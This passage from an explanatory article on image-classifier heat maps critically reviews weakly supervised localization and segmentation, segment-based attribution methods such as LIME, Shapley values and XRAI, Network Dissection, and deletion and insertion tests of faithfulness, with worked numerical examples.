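| Peaked | 100% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 5% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Spread out | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

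With a 20% threshold, the spread-out map's mask covers the whole dog and the peaked map's mask covers only its head. But each map separates the dog from the snow perfectly at a suitable threshold, so neither contains better information about where the dog is.

### What remained of the later gains

Many later methods tried to make the map cover more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the photograph during training so that the network has to recognize the object from the rest. The reported share of photographs with the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues retested class activation maps and five of these methods on three networks and three image collections.

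Choe and colleagues found that earlier papers had used localization labels without counting them as supervision. Some researchers had chosen their settings by checking results on the test photographs, and the threshold in one paper was picked by looking at a few examples. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of photographs with boxes or masks, separate from the test set, and tried 30 random settings for each method. They scored only the map for the correct class, so classification errors did not count. They scored each method at its own best threshold or, where masks were available, with a measure that covers all thresholds.

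The table shows averages over the three networks. The first two columns give the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the OpenImages column gives the pixel-wise average precision.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Best of the later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| Small network trained on the tuning photographs | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
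| Blob in the centre of every photograph | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The gains almost disappeared, with the best later method only 0.2 points better on average than the original maps. Training a network directly on the tuning photographs also worked better than using them for tuning, even with only 10 per class for ImageNet and 5 for the other two collections. The 92.0 for CUB is a special case, because every photograph shows a bird and even one example per species gives the network 200 birds to learn from.

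In a longer version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Choe and colleagues averaged the box results over three overlap requirements and used the final version of each network instead of the best-performing version from training. The original maps then scored 64.5, and the five later methods all scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower.

Choe and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why image-level labels may not be enough. Suppose an ideal classifier of small patches gives "duck" a probability of 0.95 for a duck's head, 0.7 for water and 0.5 for a duck's feet. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. They prove that a perfect outline is possible only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the label as every part of the background.

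They explain the duck example by saying that photographs of ducks show more water than feet. This only partly explains it, because the probabilities also depend on photographs without ducks. If a patch of such feet appeared only in photographs of ducks, the probability of "duck" given that patch would be 1, however rarely it appeared. One remedy they propose is adding photographs of water without ducks, which would lower the probability of "duck" given water.

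Outside a benchmark, there may be no bounding boxes for choosing a threshold. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localization performance dropped significantly when they used only class labels to choose the model and only the image to choose the threshold. Generated boxes gave results comparable to those from human-annotated boxes.

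### From image labels to a segmentation network

Weakly supervised segmentation aims for a mask instead of a box. The usual route has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on photographs with image-level labels.
2. Make a class activation map for each class in a photograph's labels. Keep the high values as seeds, and treat pixels where every map is low as background.
3. Spread the seeds to similar pixels. The result is a pseudo-mask, which gives every pixel a provisional label.
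4. Train a segmentation network on the pseudo-masks as if people had drawn them.

AffinityNet, a method from 2018, trains a second network to estimate how similar pixels are, then spreads heat between similar ones. Suppose the map has values of 1.0 on a dog's head, 0.2 on its flank and 0 on the snow. If the head and flank are similar to each other but not to the snow, one round of averaging gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 now keeps the whole dog instead of just the head. But the averaging doesn't take into account which region is the object, so heat on part of the snow would spread over the rest of the snow in the same way.

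The last step produces a network that can segment new photographs without labels. It may also reduce mistakes that vary from one pseudo-mask to another, since these can partly cancel out during training, but not mistakes that recur in every mask, such as labelling the rails under a train as "train". *Lightweight Transformer Framework for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still describes a version of this method, starting from class activation maps, as the common one.

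### Too little of the dog, too much of the railway

Seeds commonly go wrong in two ways. They may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head, because the classifier can recognize the object from that part alone. They may also include things that usually appear with the object. If nearly every photograph of a train shows rails and few other photographs do, the rails predict the label "train" almost as well as the train does.

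Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, tried to reduce both errors with a method called SEAM. They noticed that the map for a photograph can change substantially when the photograph is resized. A correct mask would simply shrink or grow with the image, but a label such as "dog" stays the same, so ordinary training gives the network no reason to keep the maps consistent. SEAM adds a penalty for the difference

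| map of the resized photograph − resized map of the original photograph |

SEAM also recalculates the value at each pixel as a weighted average over all pixels, with more weight on those that have similar features:

new value at i = Σ over j of [ s(i, j) × old value at j ] / Σ over j of s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the features at pixels i and j, with negative values set to zero.

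Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on PASCAL VOC. On the training photographs, ordinary class activation maps had a mean IoU of 47.4%. Adding the consistency penalty raised it to 49.9%, adding the averaging raised it to 55.1%, and giving difficult pixels extra weight raised it to 55.4%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the true masks to choose the best threshold. Spreading the maps with AffinityNet produced pseudo-masks that scored 63.6%, and the final segmentation network scored 64.5% on new photographs. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did no better than ordinary class activation maps, scoring 46.5% and 47.4%.

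SEAM reduced both errors on average, but not evenly across categories. It scored 2.8 points higher overall than the original AffinityNet method, which had scored 61.7% on the same type of network, but IoU fell from 68.1% to 58.2% for trains and from 49.6% to 40.4% for boats. No other category fell by more than two points. Trains and boats usually appear with rails and water, and a map that includes the rails at every image size gets no consistency penalty for them. This may explain the drop, although the published figures do not show which pixels were wrong.

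SAM's masks have much sharper outlines but no class names, so the classes must come from another source, as *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) points out. One solution, from *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhanced Pseudo Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), is to match each SAM mask to the pseudo-label that it overlaps most. Another is to prompt SAM with clicks on the hottest points of the heat map. A click on the head may return only the head, so *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) prefers SAM's masks of whole objects to its masks of parts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) notes that if the map is too coarse, a click may land on the wrong thing and return an accurate mask of it.

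These methods use SAM after the classifier has made its maps. *From SAM to CAMs* (Kweon and Yoon, 2024) introduces S2C, a method that uses SAM while training the classifier. One part of S2C uses SAM's segments to shape the classifier's features. The other takes prompts from the classifier's map for each class, gives them to SAM, and merges the resulting masks according to how reliable both SAM and the map seem. The classifier then trains on the merged masks, which improves the class activation maps themselves.

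SAM is well suited to correcting incomplete coverage because it can extend a seed on a dog's head to the whole dog. It is less suited to removing the rails from a train's mask. If the heat map highlights the rails, SAM can return an accurate mask of them, which then gets the label "train". Correcting this error requires information about what a train is, which SAM's outlines do not contain.

### Current accuracy

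The table shows mean IoU for some methods that use image-level labels, on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, which is larger and has more categories. SSR and *DiCLIP* (2026) build on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The figures for S2C and SSR come from *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Year | VOC validation | VOC test | COCO validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2020 | 64.5% | 65.7% | – |
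| S2C | 2024 | 78.2% | 77.5% | 49.8% |
| DiCLIP | 2026 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 48.7% |
| SSR | 2026 | 79.5% | 79.6% | 50.6% |
| ModuSeg | 2026 | 86.3% | 86.6% | 56.7% |

Training with image-level labels also now works nearly as well as training with hand-drawn boxes. For methods that use the segmentation network DeepLabV2, *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) lists best results on the VOC validation photographs of 77.2% with image-level labels and 77.4% with boxes.

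But the most accurate methods in the table no longer rely on image-level labels alone. ModuSeg gets its outlines from EntitySeg, a separate, pretrained segmentation model. To name a region, it finds the 25 most similar examples in a bank of labelled regions from the training photographs and takes a majority vote of their labels. A CLIP-based model made the masks for this bank, and the image-level labels ruled out classes that were not in the photograph. This filter alone raised the quality of the masks from 68.7% to 78.8%.

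He and colleagues also replaced parts of the system with human annotations. Using human-drawn masks in the bank raised the VOC result only from 86.3% to 86.7%, while using human-drawn outlines for the new photographs raised it to 95.7%, so most of the remaining error came from the outlines. ModuSeg doesn't need a class activation map at any stage, so its accuracy isn't evidence that such maps have become better explanations.

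### The argument from overlap

The argument that a heat map for "husky" is faithful because it covers the husky has three premises: that the network relied on the dog, that a faithful map highlights what the network relied on, and that this map highlights the dog.

We usually make the map to find out whether the network relied on the dog, so we can't assume that it did. A correct label doesn't prove it either, because a classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow will still correctly label every wolf in the snow.

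A faithful heat map doesn't have to cover the whole object. If the network used only a husky's head, and the head makes up a fifth of the dog's area in the image, a faithful map can have an intersection over union (IoU) of at most 0.2 with the dog's outline. Scoring maps by overlap therefore favours those that also highlight the rest of the body, whether or not the network used it.

We can see whether the map highlights the dog by looking at it. But even if all three premises are true, the map might highlight the dog for reasons unrelated to the network. In Choe and colleagues' tests, a blob in the centre of every ImageNet photograph gave a good bounding box 52.5% of the time without using a network. The table compares a faithful map with one that highlights the dog whatever the network does.

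| The network relied on | Faithful map | Map that always highlights the dog |
|---|---|---|
| The dog | Overlaps the dog | Overlaps the dog |
| The snow | Misses the dog | Overlaps the dog |

If we judge heat maps by how much they overlap the object's mask, the map that doesn't depend on the network scores well in both cases, but the faithful map scores poorly when the network relied on the snow, which is when we most need a faithful map.

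The best argument for measuring overlap is that it can expose very bad methods. If most networks rely mostly on objects, a method whose maps were largely noise would get a lower average score. Photographs with two objects make a stricter test, because a map for "cat" should then highlight the cat and not the dog. A method that always produced the same blob would fail this test. Overlap is even more informative if there is separate evidence that the network relied on the object, such as its answer staying the same when the background is replaced. Without such evidence, a small improvement in overlap might come from more faithful maps or from maps that only look more like objects.

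### The pointing game

The pointing game is a simpler version of the same test. A map scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the object's outline, and the overall score is the share of hits. The test needs no threshold, and it doesn't penalize a map for highlighting only part of the object, such as the head. Eshghi and colleagues class it as a measure of localization, along with versions that use the whole high-valued area.

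If an object fills half the photograph, a random point hits it 50% of the time, so scores in the pointing game depend heavily on object size. The score also depends only on where the map's maximum falls. A map with 51% of its heat on one pixel of the dog and 49% spread over the snow gets the same score as a map with all of its heat on the dog.

The game can also score the wrong explanation higher. In the earlier example, the Grad-CAM++ map for "wolf" was hottest on the dog's ear, which counts as a hit. The map of exact contributions was hottest on the snow, where most of the wolf score came from, but that counts as a miss.

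### Comparisons with clinicians' outlines

In medicine, specialists draw the outlines, and a wrong explanation could affect a patient's treatment. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of 10 conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. They also measured how well other radiologists matched these outlines, as a human benchmark.

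Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on conditions that were small or had complex shapes. The coarse grid would explain at least part of this. On a 7 by 7 grid over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels. If a lesion of 16 by 16 pixels lies within one cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, the IoU is only 256 / 1,024 = 0.25, even though that is the best possible cell.

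Grad-CAM also located the conditions better when the network was more confident. Perhaps obvious lesions are easier both to diagnose and to highlight. Or, as with the brain tumours described earlier, some maps may have missed the lesion because the network really did rely on other parts of the image.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia. It measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel of the abnormality has a higher value than every other pixel.

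| Condition | Eight heat-map methods | Network trained to locate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.40 (U-Net) |
| Pneumonia | 0.16 to 0.52 | 0.60 (RetinaNet) |

The comparison networks had learned from outlines or boxes, while the classifiers behind the heat maps had learned only from labels, so it is not surprising that the comparison networks did better. The result is still useful to a hospital that wants to know where an abnormality is, because it shows that the hospital should use a network trained for that purpose. Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps changed when they randomized the network's weights, which is more relevant to faithfulness than comparing the maps with outlines.

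Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, an article about the chest X-ray study, suggests that heat maps could help doctors see whether a model is mistakenly focusing on irrelevant spots. To do that, a map must highlight an irrelevant spot when the model relies on it, and such a map would match the outline of the disease poorly. Both medical studies are good evidence that heat maps are unreliable for locating disease, but much weaker evidence about how often the maps misrepresent the network.

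### What SAM adds to a cleaned map

Methods that make better masks can also make the maps worse as explanations. Suppose a classifier recognizes a husky by its muzzle alone, and the class activation map correctly highlights the muzzle. If we click on the muzzle in SAM and use the resulting mask as the new map, it covers the whole dog, including the tail. SAM includes the tail because it learned from other images what belongs to an object, but painting over the tail might not change the classifier's husky score at all.

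The new map would score higher on every test of overlap with the dog, and its sharp outline would look more convincing. But its values would no longer add up to the class score. Spreading heat to similar pixels has the same effect, even without SAM. Eshghi and colleagues list "mixed-source evidence" among the recurring weaknesses of explanations that use models such as SAM and CLIP.

With S2C, the classifier learns from SAM's masks, so its map may accurately show what this new classifier relies on. But the map doesn't explain the original classifier, which may have relied on different parts of the image. To explain the original classifier, we need its own map from before any cleaning.

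## Explaining a prediction segment by segment

Segmentation can also help explain the original classifier. We cut the photograph into segments, alter some of them, run the classifier again and record how the class score changes. This directly measures how the score depends on the segments, and it works for any classifier we can run, even if we cannot see its feature maps or gradients. The segments don't need labels, and a grid of squares would work.

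### Two segments, two pairs of numbers

Suppose we cut the husky photograph into the animal and the snow, and the wolf score is as follows:

| Left in the photograph | Wolf score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Animal only | 5 |
| Snow only | 3 |
| Both | 10 |

Removing the animal from the full photograph lowers the score from 10 to 3, a drop of 7. Removing only the snow lowers it to 5, a drop of 5. The animal alone scores 5 and the snow alone scores 3, and the other 2 points appear only when both are present. The two drops add up to 12, more than the whole score, because each includes those 2 points.

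Shapley values avoid this by averaging each segment's effect on the prediction over every order in which we could add the segments to an empty picture. ShapleyCAM approximates these values for the cells of a grid.

The animal adds 5 to the score if it comes first and 7 if it comes after the snow, so its value is the average, 6. The snow adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the animal, so its value is 4. The values always add up to the score of the full photograph minus the score with everything removed, which is 10 here.

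To know whether the network would still answer "wolf" without the snow, we need the drop of 5. The 6 and 4 divide the 10 points fairly, but no single removal in this example changes the score by 6 or 4.

Removing segments one at a time can also miss evidence. If either of two patches of snow is enough to raise the score by 6, removing just one doesn't change the score, even though each patch has a Shapley value of 3. A photograph of a snowy field contains many such patches, so we have to remove several at once. But 10 segments have 1,024 possible combinations, and 60 have more than 10¹⁸, so in practice researchers test only a sample.

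### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to find the image patches they showed to their students. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes its default steps:

1. Cut the photograph into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. The usual algorithm, quickshift, made about 60 per photograph in the paper's tests.
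2. Make 1,000 copies of the photograph. In each copy, switch every superpixel on or off at random, with equal probability, and fill the ones that are off with their own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output as a constant plus one coefficient for each superpixel that is on. Copies that keep more of the photograph count for more.
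5. Highlight the superpixels with the highest positive coefficients, usually five.

The weight of a copy in step 4 is

weight = exp(−8 × (1 − √(share of superpixels that are on))²)

which is 1 for the full photograph, about 0.5 for a copy with half its superpixels on, and 0.0003 for a copy with none.

If all copies counted equally, each coefficient would be the average score with the segment minus the average score without it. That gives 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 for the animal and 6.5 − 2.5 = 4 for the snow, the same as the Shapley values. With the default weights, the empty picture hardly counts, so the fit depends almost entirely on the other three scores. The coefficients are then almost exactly 7 and 5, which is how much the score drops when only the animal or only the snow is removed. With 60 superpixels, however, nearly every copy is missing between a third and two thirds of them. The coefficients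 then describe how the classifier responds to photographs with many segments missing, although LIME is meant to explain its behaviour close to the original photograph.

With more than two segments, LIME and Shapley values differ even if all copies count equally. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is completely visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels, LIME gives each a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For four superpixels, that is 1/8 each, because a superpixel only makes a difference when the other three are on, which happens in one copy out of eight. The Shapley values would be 1/4 each, and removing any one of the four would lower the output by 1. LIME picks the right superpixels, but its coefficients shrink as the shape spans more of them, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape.

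The paper also proves that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. But the number of copies needed to guarantee this grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and includes a factor of e⁶⁴ at the default settings. The proof therefore gives little assurance about a run with 1,000 copies, so it is worth running LIME more than once.

### XRAI

Gradients can explain a prediction with less computation. The integrated gradients method gradually changes the image from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in that pixel. The results add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui added up these values within each superpixel and compared the five highest superpixels with LIME's top five. On three ImageNet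 networks, the IoU was 0.35 to 0.43, which means the lists shared about three of their five entries. Random choices would give an IoU of 0.05. Integrated gradients took 20 steps, compared with 1,000 runs of the network for LIME.

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) builds a heat map by summing pixel values within each segment, so it never removes a segment from the photograph. It divides the photograph six times, from fine to coarse, so that the result depends less on any one division, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include its edges. It then computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, because with a black baseline alone, a black pixel gets a value of exactly 0, and the map for a black beetle highlighted the bright background instead. Starting from an empty mask, XRAI repeatedly adds the segment with the highest value per pixel and ranks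 the segments in the order it adds them.

Summing attributions over regions helps because the values for single pixels are unreliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions of two pixels in which slightly changing either pixel would flip the output. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a value of zero, but the sum for the pair was still correct.

"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" tested the maps by starting with a blurred photograph, sharpening the highest-ranked areas first and recording how quickly the network recovered its answer. XRAI and Grad-CAM were almost tied across two networks and two versions of this test. XRAI was ahead in three of the four comparisons by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Grad-CAM was ahead in the other by 0.011 (0.760 against 0.749). XRAI was clearly better at locating objects, scoring 0.836 against 0.742 on one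 measure, but segments that follow edges would improve that score regardless of which parts of the image the network relied on.

*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain why a network predicted that a button on a phone screen could be tapped. XRAI's map may highlight nearby text that cannot itself be tapped, because the network's prediction might change without it. The paper also notes that XRAI's values cannot be compared between images.

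### Explain Any Concept and later methods

Superpixels divide a dog into many patches, which are hard to interpret one by one. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM's masks instead and calculates a Shapley value for each. Running the classifier on enough combinations took more than 24 hours per image, so the method first trains a small substitute:

1. SAM divides the photograph into masks.
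2. The classifier runs on a sample of copies with some of the masks hidden.
3. A small network learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs from the list of visible masks. Its last layer is copied from the classifier and stays fixed.
4. The method estimates the Shapley values from 50,000 random combinations, using the small network.
5. It shows the masks that contribute most and hides the rest.

This takes about four minutes. The substitute is trained for a single photograph, and the Shapley values explain the original classifier only as well as the substitute imitates it.

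Sun and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 by revealing segments in order of importance and measuring the class probability. On ImageNet, it scored 83.4, against 76.6 for LIME and 75.2 for DeepLIFT. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 23.8, against 25.3 for both. The other methods used superpixels, so part of the gain may come from SAM's masks rather than from the Shapley values. In another experiment that revealed segments, a purely linear substitute, similar to LIME's, scored 78.1, and the substitute with the copied layer scored 81.8.

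Six graduate students also chose the most understandable explanation for 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they preferred Explain Any Concept on 137 of those. This is good evidence that people prefer explanations that show whole objects, but the students could not tell from the picture whether the classifier relied on the whole object.

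SAM's masks overlap and leave gaps, so they need tidying before we can switch them on and off separately. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) arrange the masks in a tree, with a car above its doors and windows. They discard masks of fewer than 500 pixels and assign any leftover pixels to the nearest segment. They then run LIME on the large segments, and can split the most important ones into their parts and run it again.

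*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) extends the approach to models that give written answers to questions about images. It hides combinations of objects, measures how much the meaning of the answer changes, and estimates Shapley values from the results. It begins by hiding one object at a time, and reports a correlation of 92% between the resulting changes and the exact Shapley values. Hiding objects one at a time may therefore be enough to rank them, though the changes still don't add up to the total.

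In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) object to fixing the segments in advance, because a method like LIME cannot recover from bad cuts. ShapBPT merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger regions until one region covers the image. It then works back down this tree, splitting whichever region has the highest total value, so it uses most of its runs on the parts that seem to matter. To save more runs, it switches regions in other branches on or off as a whole. SAM's masks do not form the regular tree that this calculation needs. Twenty people ranked four kinds of map by how well they helped explain a prediction, and put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33% and LIME in 10%.

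### Where the cuts fall

Changing the segment boundaries can change the explanation even if the classifier and the photograph stay the same. Suppose we split the animal in the first example into a head and a body, and the network needs both to recognize it. The head or body alone then adds nothing, and the scores are otherwise unchanged.

| Segments | Shapley values | Highest-ranked segment |
|---|---|---|
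| Animal, snow | 6, 4 | Animal |
| Head, body, snow | 3.17, 3.17, 3.67 | Snow |

The head and body together contribute slightly more to the prediction than the animal did as a single segment, but the snow now ranks first. A method that highlights only the top segment would suggest that the classifier relies mainly on the animal under the first segmentation and mainly on the snow under the second.

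Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much the choice of segments matters for LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms using different segments. Consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same image. The next column gives the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear model reproduced (R²). The last column gives the class probability as the most important segments are revealed, and higher values are better.

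| Segments | Consistency | R² | Revealing segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Using text boxes as segments also revealed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the documents, a shortcut that superpixels often hid. But the plain grid gave the most consistent results, even though it ignores the text. When Telnoff and colleagues filled the space around the text boxes with finer and finer grids, consistency fell from 0.88 to 0.62. LIME is probably more stable with fewer segments because it has fewer coefficients to estimate, so stable results are not evidence that the segment boundaries are well placed. Even with text boxes, LIME's linear model failed to explain almost half of the variation in the network's output.

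*LIMEcraft* (2021) lets people draw the segments themselves, because automatic superpixels often go wrong when an image is noisy or one object partly covers another.

### What fills the hole

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a segment can only be removed by replacing it with something else. By default, LIME uses the segment's average colour. The average colour of snow is almost white, so a classifier that responds to a light background would barely react to the replacement. A classifier that just adds up the brightness of the snow would give exactly the same score, because the average colour preserves the total. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important segment can have a coefficient close to zero if its replacement resembles the original.

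Other methods fill hidden segments differently. ShapBPT's main experiment and *MorphoSHAP* (2026) use grey, Telnoff and colleagues use black, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses the average of 50 random photographs. Each fill produces a different "empty" picture with its own class score, so the total that the Shapley values divide can also change.

Filling a segment with a flat colour also produces an image unlike any in the classifier's training data, so the score may fall because of the strange patch rather than the missing content. SAM's accurate outlines may add to the problem, because a grey hole in the exact shape of a dog still shows its outline. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves the colours and rough shapes.

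*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) replaces LIME's grey patches with content from an image generator. The result looks more natural, but if the image shows a husky surrounded by snow, the generator may well fill the hole with more snow. The score would then stay the same, which would show only that this patch of snow was replaceable. To learn how the network would classify the husky on grass, we would have to tell the generator to fill in grass.

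*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports that deleting the regions people had marked as evidence for a label lowered a ResNet-50's score much more than deleting random regions of the same size, so the marked regions did matter. But deleting oversized regions, or the whole image, could lower the score even more. A large drop in the score is therefore not evidence that a segment has the right boundaries, and comparisons between segments should account for their size.

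Another option is to train a classifier on separate segments, so that cut-out segments resemble its training data. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) does this with SAM's masks. The network scores each segment for each class and combines the scores with weights, so we can read each segment's contribution to the class score, much as a class activation map shows each cell's contribution. As with the rebuilt VGG, this explains the new classifier, not an existing one.

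### Network Dissection

Labelled segments can also help to identify what a single feature map responds to across many photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares each feature map, which it calls a unit, with segments that people have labelled as objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials or colours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the whole labelled collection through the network and record the feature map's values at every position.
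2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge the map for each image and keep the area above the threshold as a mask.
4. For each concept, calculate the IoU of the masks and the labelled segments, adding up the areas over all images. The feature map counts as a detector of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

This minimum is low partly because the masks are small. If snow covered 5% of all pixels and the mask covered 0.5%, the IoU could not exceed 0.1 even if every pixel of the mask were on snow. But a low minimum also allows poor matches. A mask of 500 pixels that shares only 58 with 1,000 pixels of snow has an IoU of 58 / 1,442 ≈ 0.04, although 88% of the mask is outside the snow. A detector's name is therefore the best match from a fixed list, and may describe only a small part of what the feature map responds to.

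As in Yu and colleagues' study, textures are more prominent in early layers and objects in later ones. Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of feature maps match concepts as well as single feature maps do. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that the network's own feature maps are significantly easier to interpret than such mixtures. This supports treating each feature map as a meaningful unit, as class activation maps do.

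A network may not use a feature map that detects snow to recognize wolves. If the map's weight for "wolf" is 0, it adds nothing to the wolf score, and if its weight is the same for every class, it has no effect on the probabilities. The map's IoU with snow does not depend on the later layers, so it cannot be used to detect either case.

To find out whether the network uses the detector, we need the detector's contribution to the score or the effect of switching it off. *CE-FAM* (2025) reports each concept's contribution as well as its region. Switching off one feature map at a time, as Ablation-CAM does, can still underestimate the role of snow. If several feature maps detect snow and any one of them is enough to keep the score up, switching off each one alone will barely lower the score, as with the two patches of snow. The effect will appear only when we switch them all off together.

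## Testing whether a heat map is faithful to the network

We don't know the correct heat map for an ordinary network, so researchers test maps indirectly. Each test measures a proxy for faithfulness, such as how fast a class probability falls when we remove the hottest pixels, or how much the map changes when we randomize the network's weights. A map can pass one test and fail another, so we need to know what a test measures to interpret a good score.

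### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels in order of their heat-map value, hottest first, and records the class probability after each step. *RISE* (2018), which proposed this test and its counterpart, insertion, scores a map by the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the probability of "wolf" is 0.9 for the full photograph, then 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after we remove 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. Averaging the height of the curve over the four steps gives

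area = (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.23

If we instead remove the pixels in random order and get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, the area is 0.54. A smaller area is better, so the map does better than chance. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels. If one map gives three regions the values 100%, 99% and 1%, and another gives them 100%, 2% and 1%, the two maps get the same score, although they assign very different importance to the second region. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, as it does when we remove whole segments.

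According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that sharply pick out a few important spots score better on deletion, because the probability falls early. Maps that spread their heat score better on insertion, because the first pixels restored include more of the supporting evidence. Using a finer grid for the paper's own maps improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an image unlike anything the network has seen.

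Two studies show how much the result can depend on the photographs. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a similar network to recognize crop diseases, mostly from photographs of leaves. Both studies tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images, replacing the removed pixels with those from a blurred copy. The table gives the range of the two methods' scores.

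| Photographs | Test | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 to 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Hand signs | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.774 to 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Leaves | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.340 to 0.356 | 0.225 |
| Leaves | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.925 to 0.932 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, the maps did much better than a random order on both tests. For leaves, they did slightly better on the insertion test and worse on the deletion test. Mandal and colleagues point out that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so plenty of evidence remains after the hottest region is deleted. They conclude that insertion is more informative for such images. The explanation is plausible, but they preferred insertion only after seeing which test the maps had passed.

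The random order is also a poor control. It damages the texture of the whole leaf by scattering small holes over it, while a heat map removes one connected patch. A map with no information about the network might therefore do worse than the random order on deletion. A fairer control would have the same smoothness and size as the real map, such as the map of a different photograph or a blob in the centre. Neither study reports one. The hand-sign result needs this control too, because a central blob might beat a random order if most of the hands were near the centre.

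### Average drop

Average drop, which came with Grad-CAM++, tests whether the highlighted region is enough for the network to keep its answer. We multiply the photograph by its heat map, so that cold areas turn dark, and run the network again. For each photograph,

drop = max(0, confidence before − confidence after) / confidence before

If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on one photograph and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another, the drops are 33% and 0%, and the average is 17%. Researchers usually also report the share of photographs on which the confidence rose. Cai's fake method showed that a map can score well by leaving most of the photograph visible.

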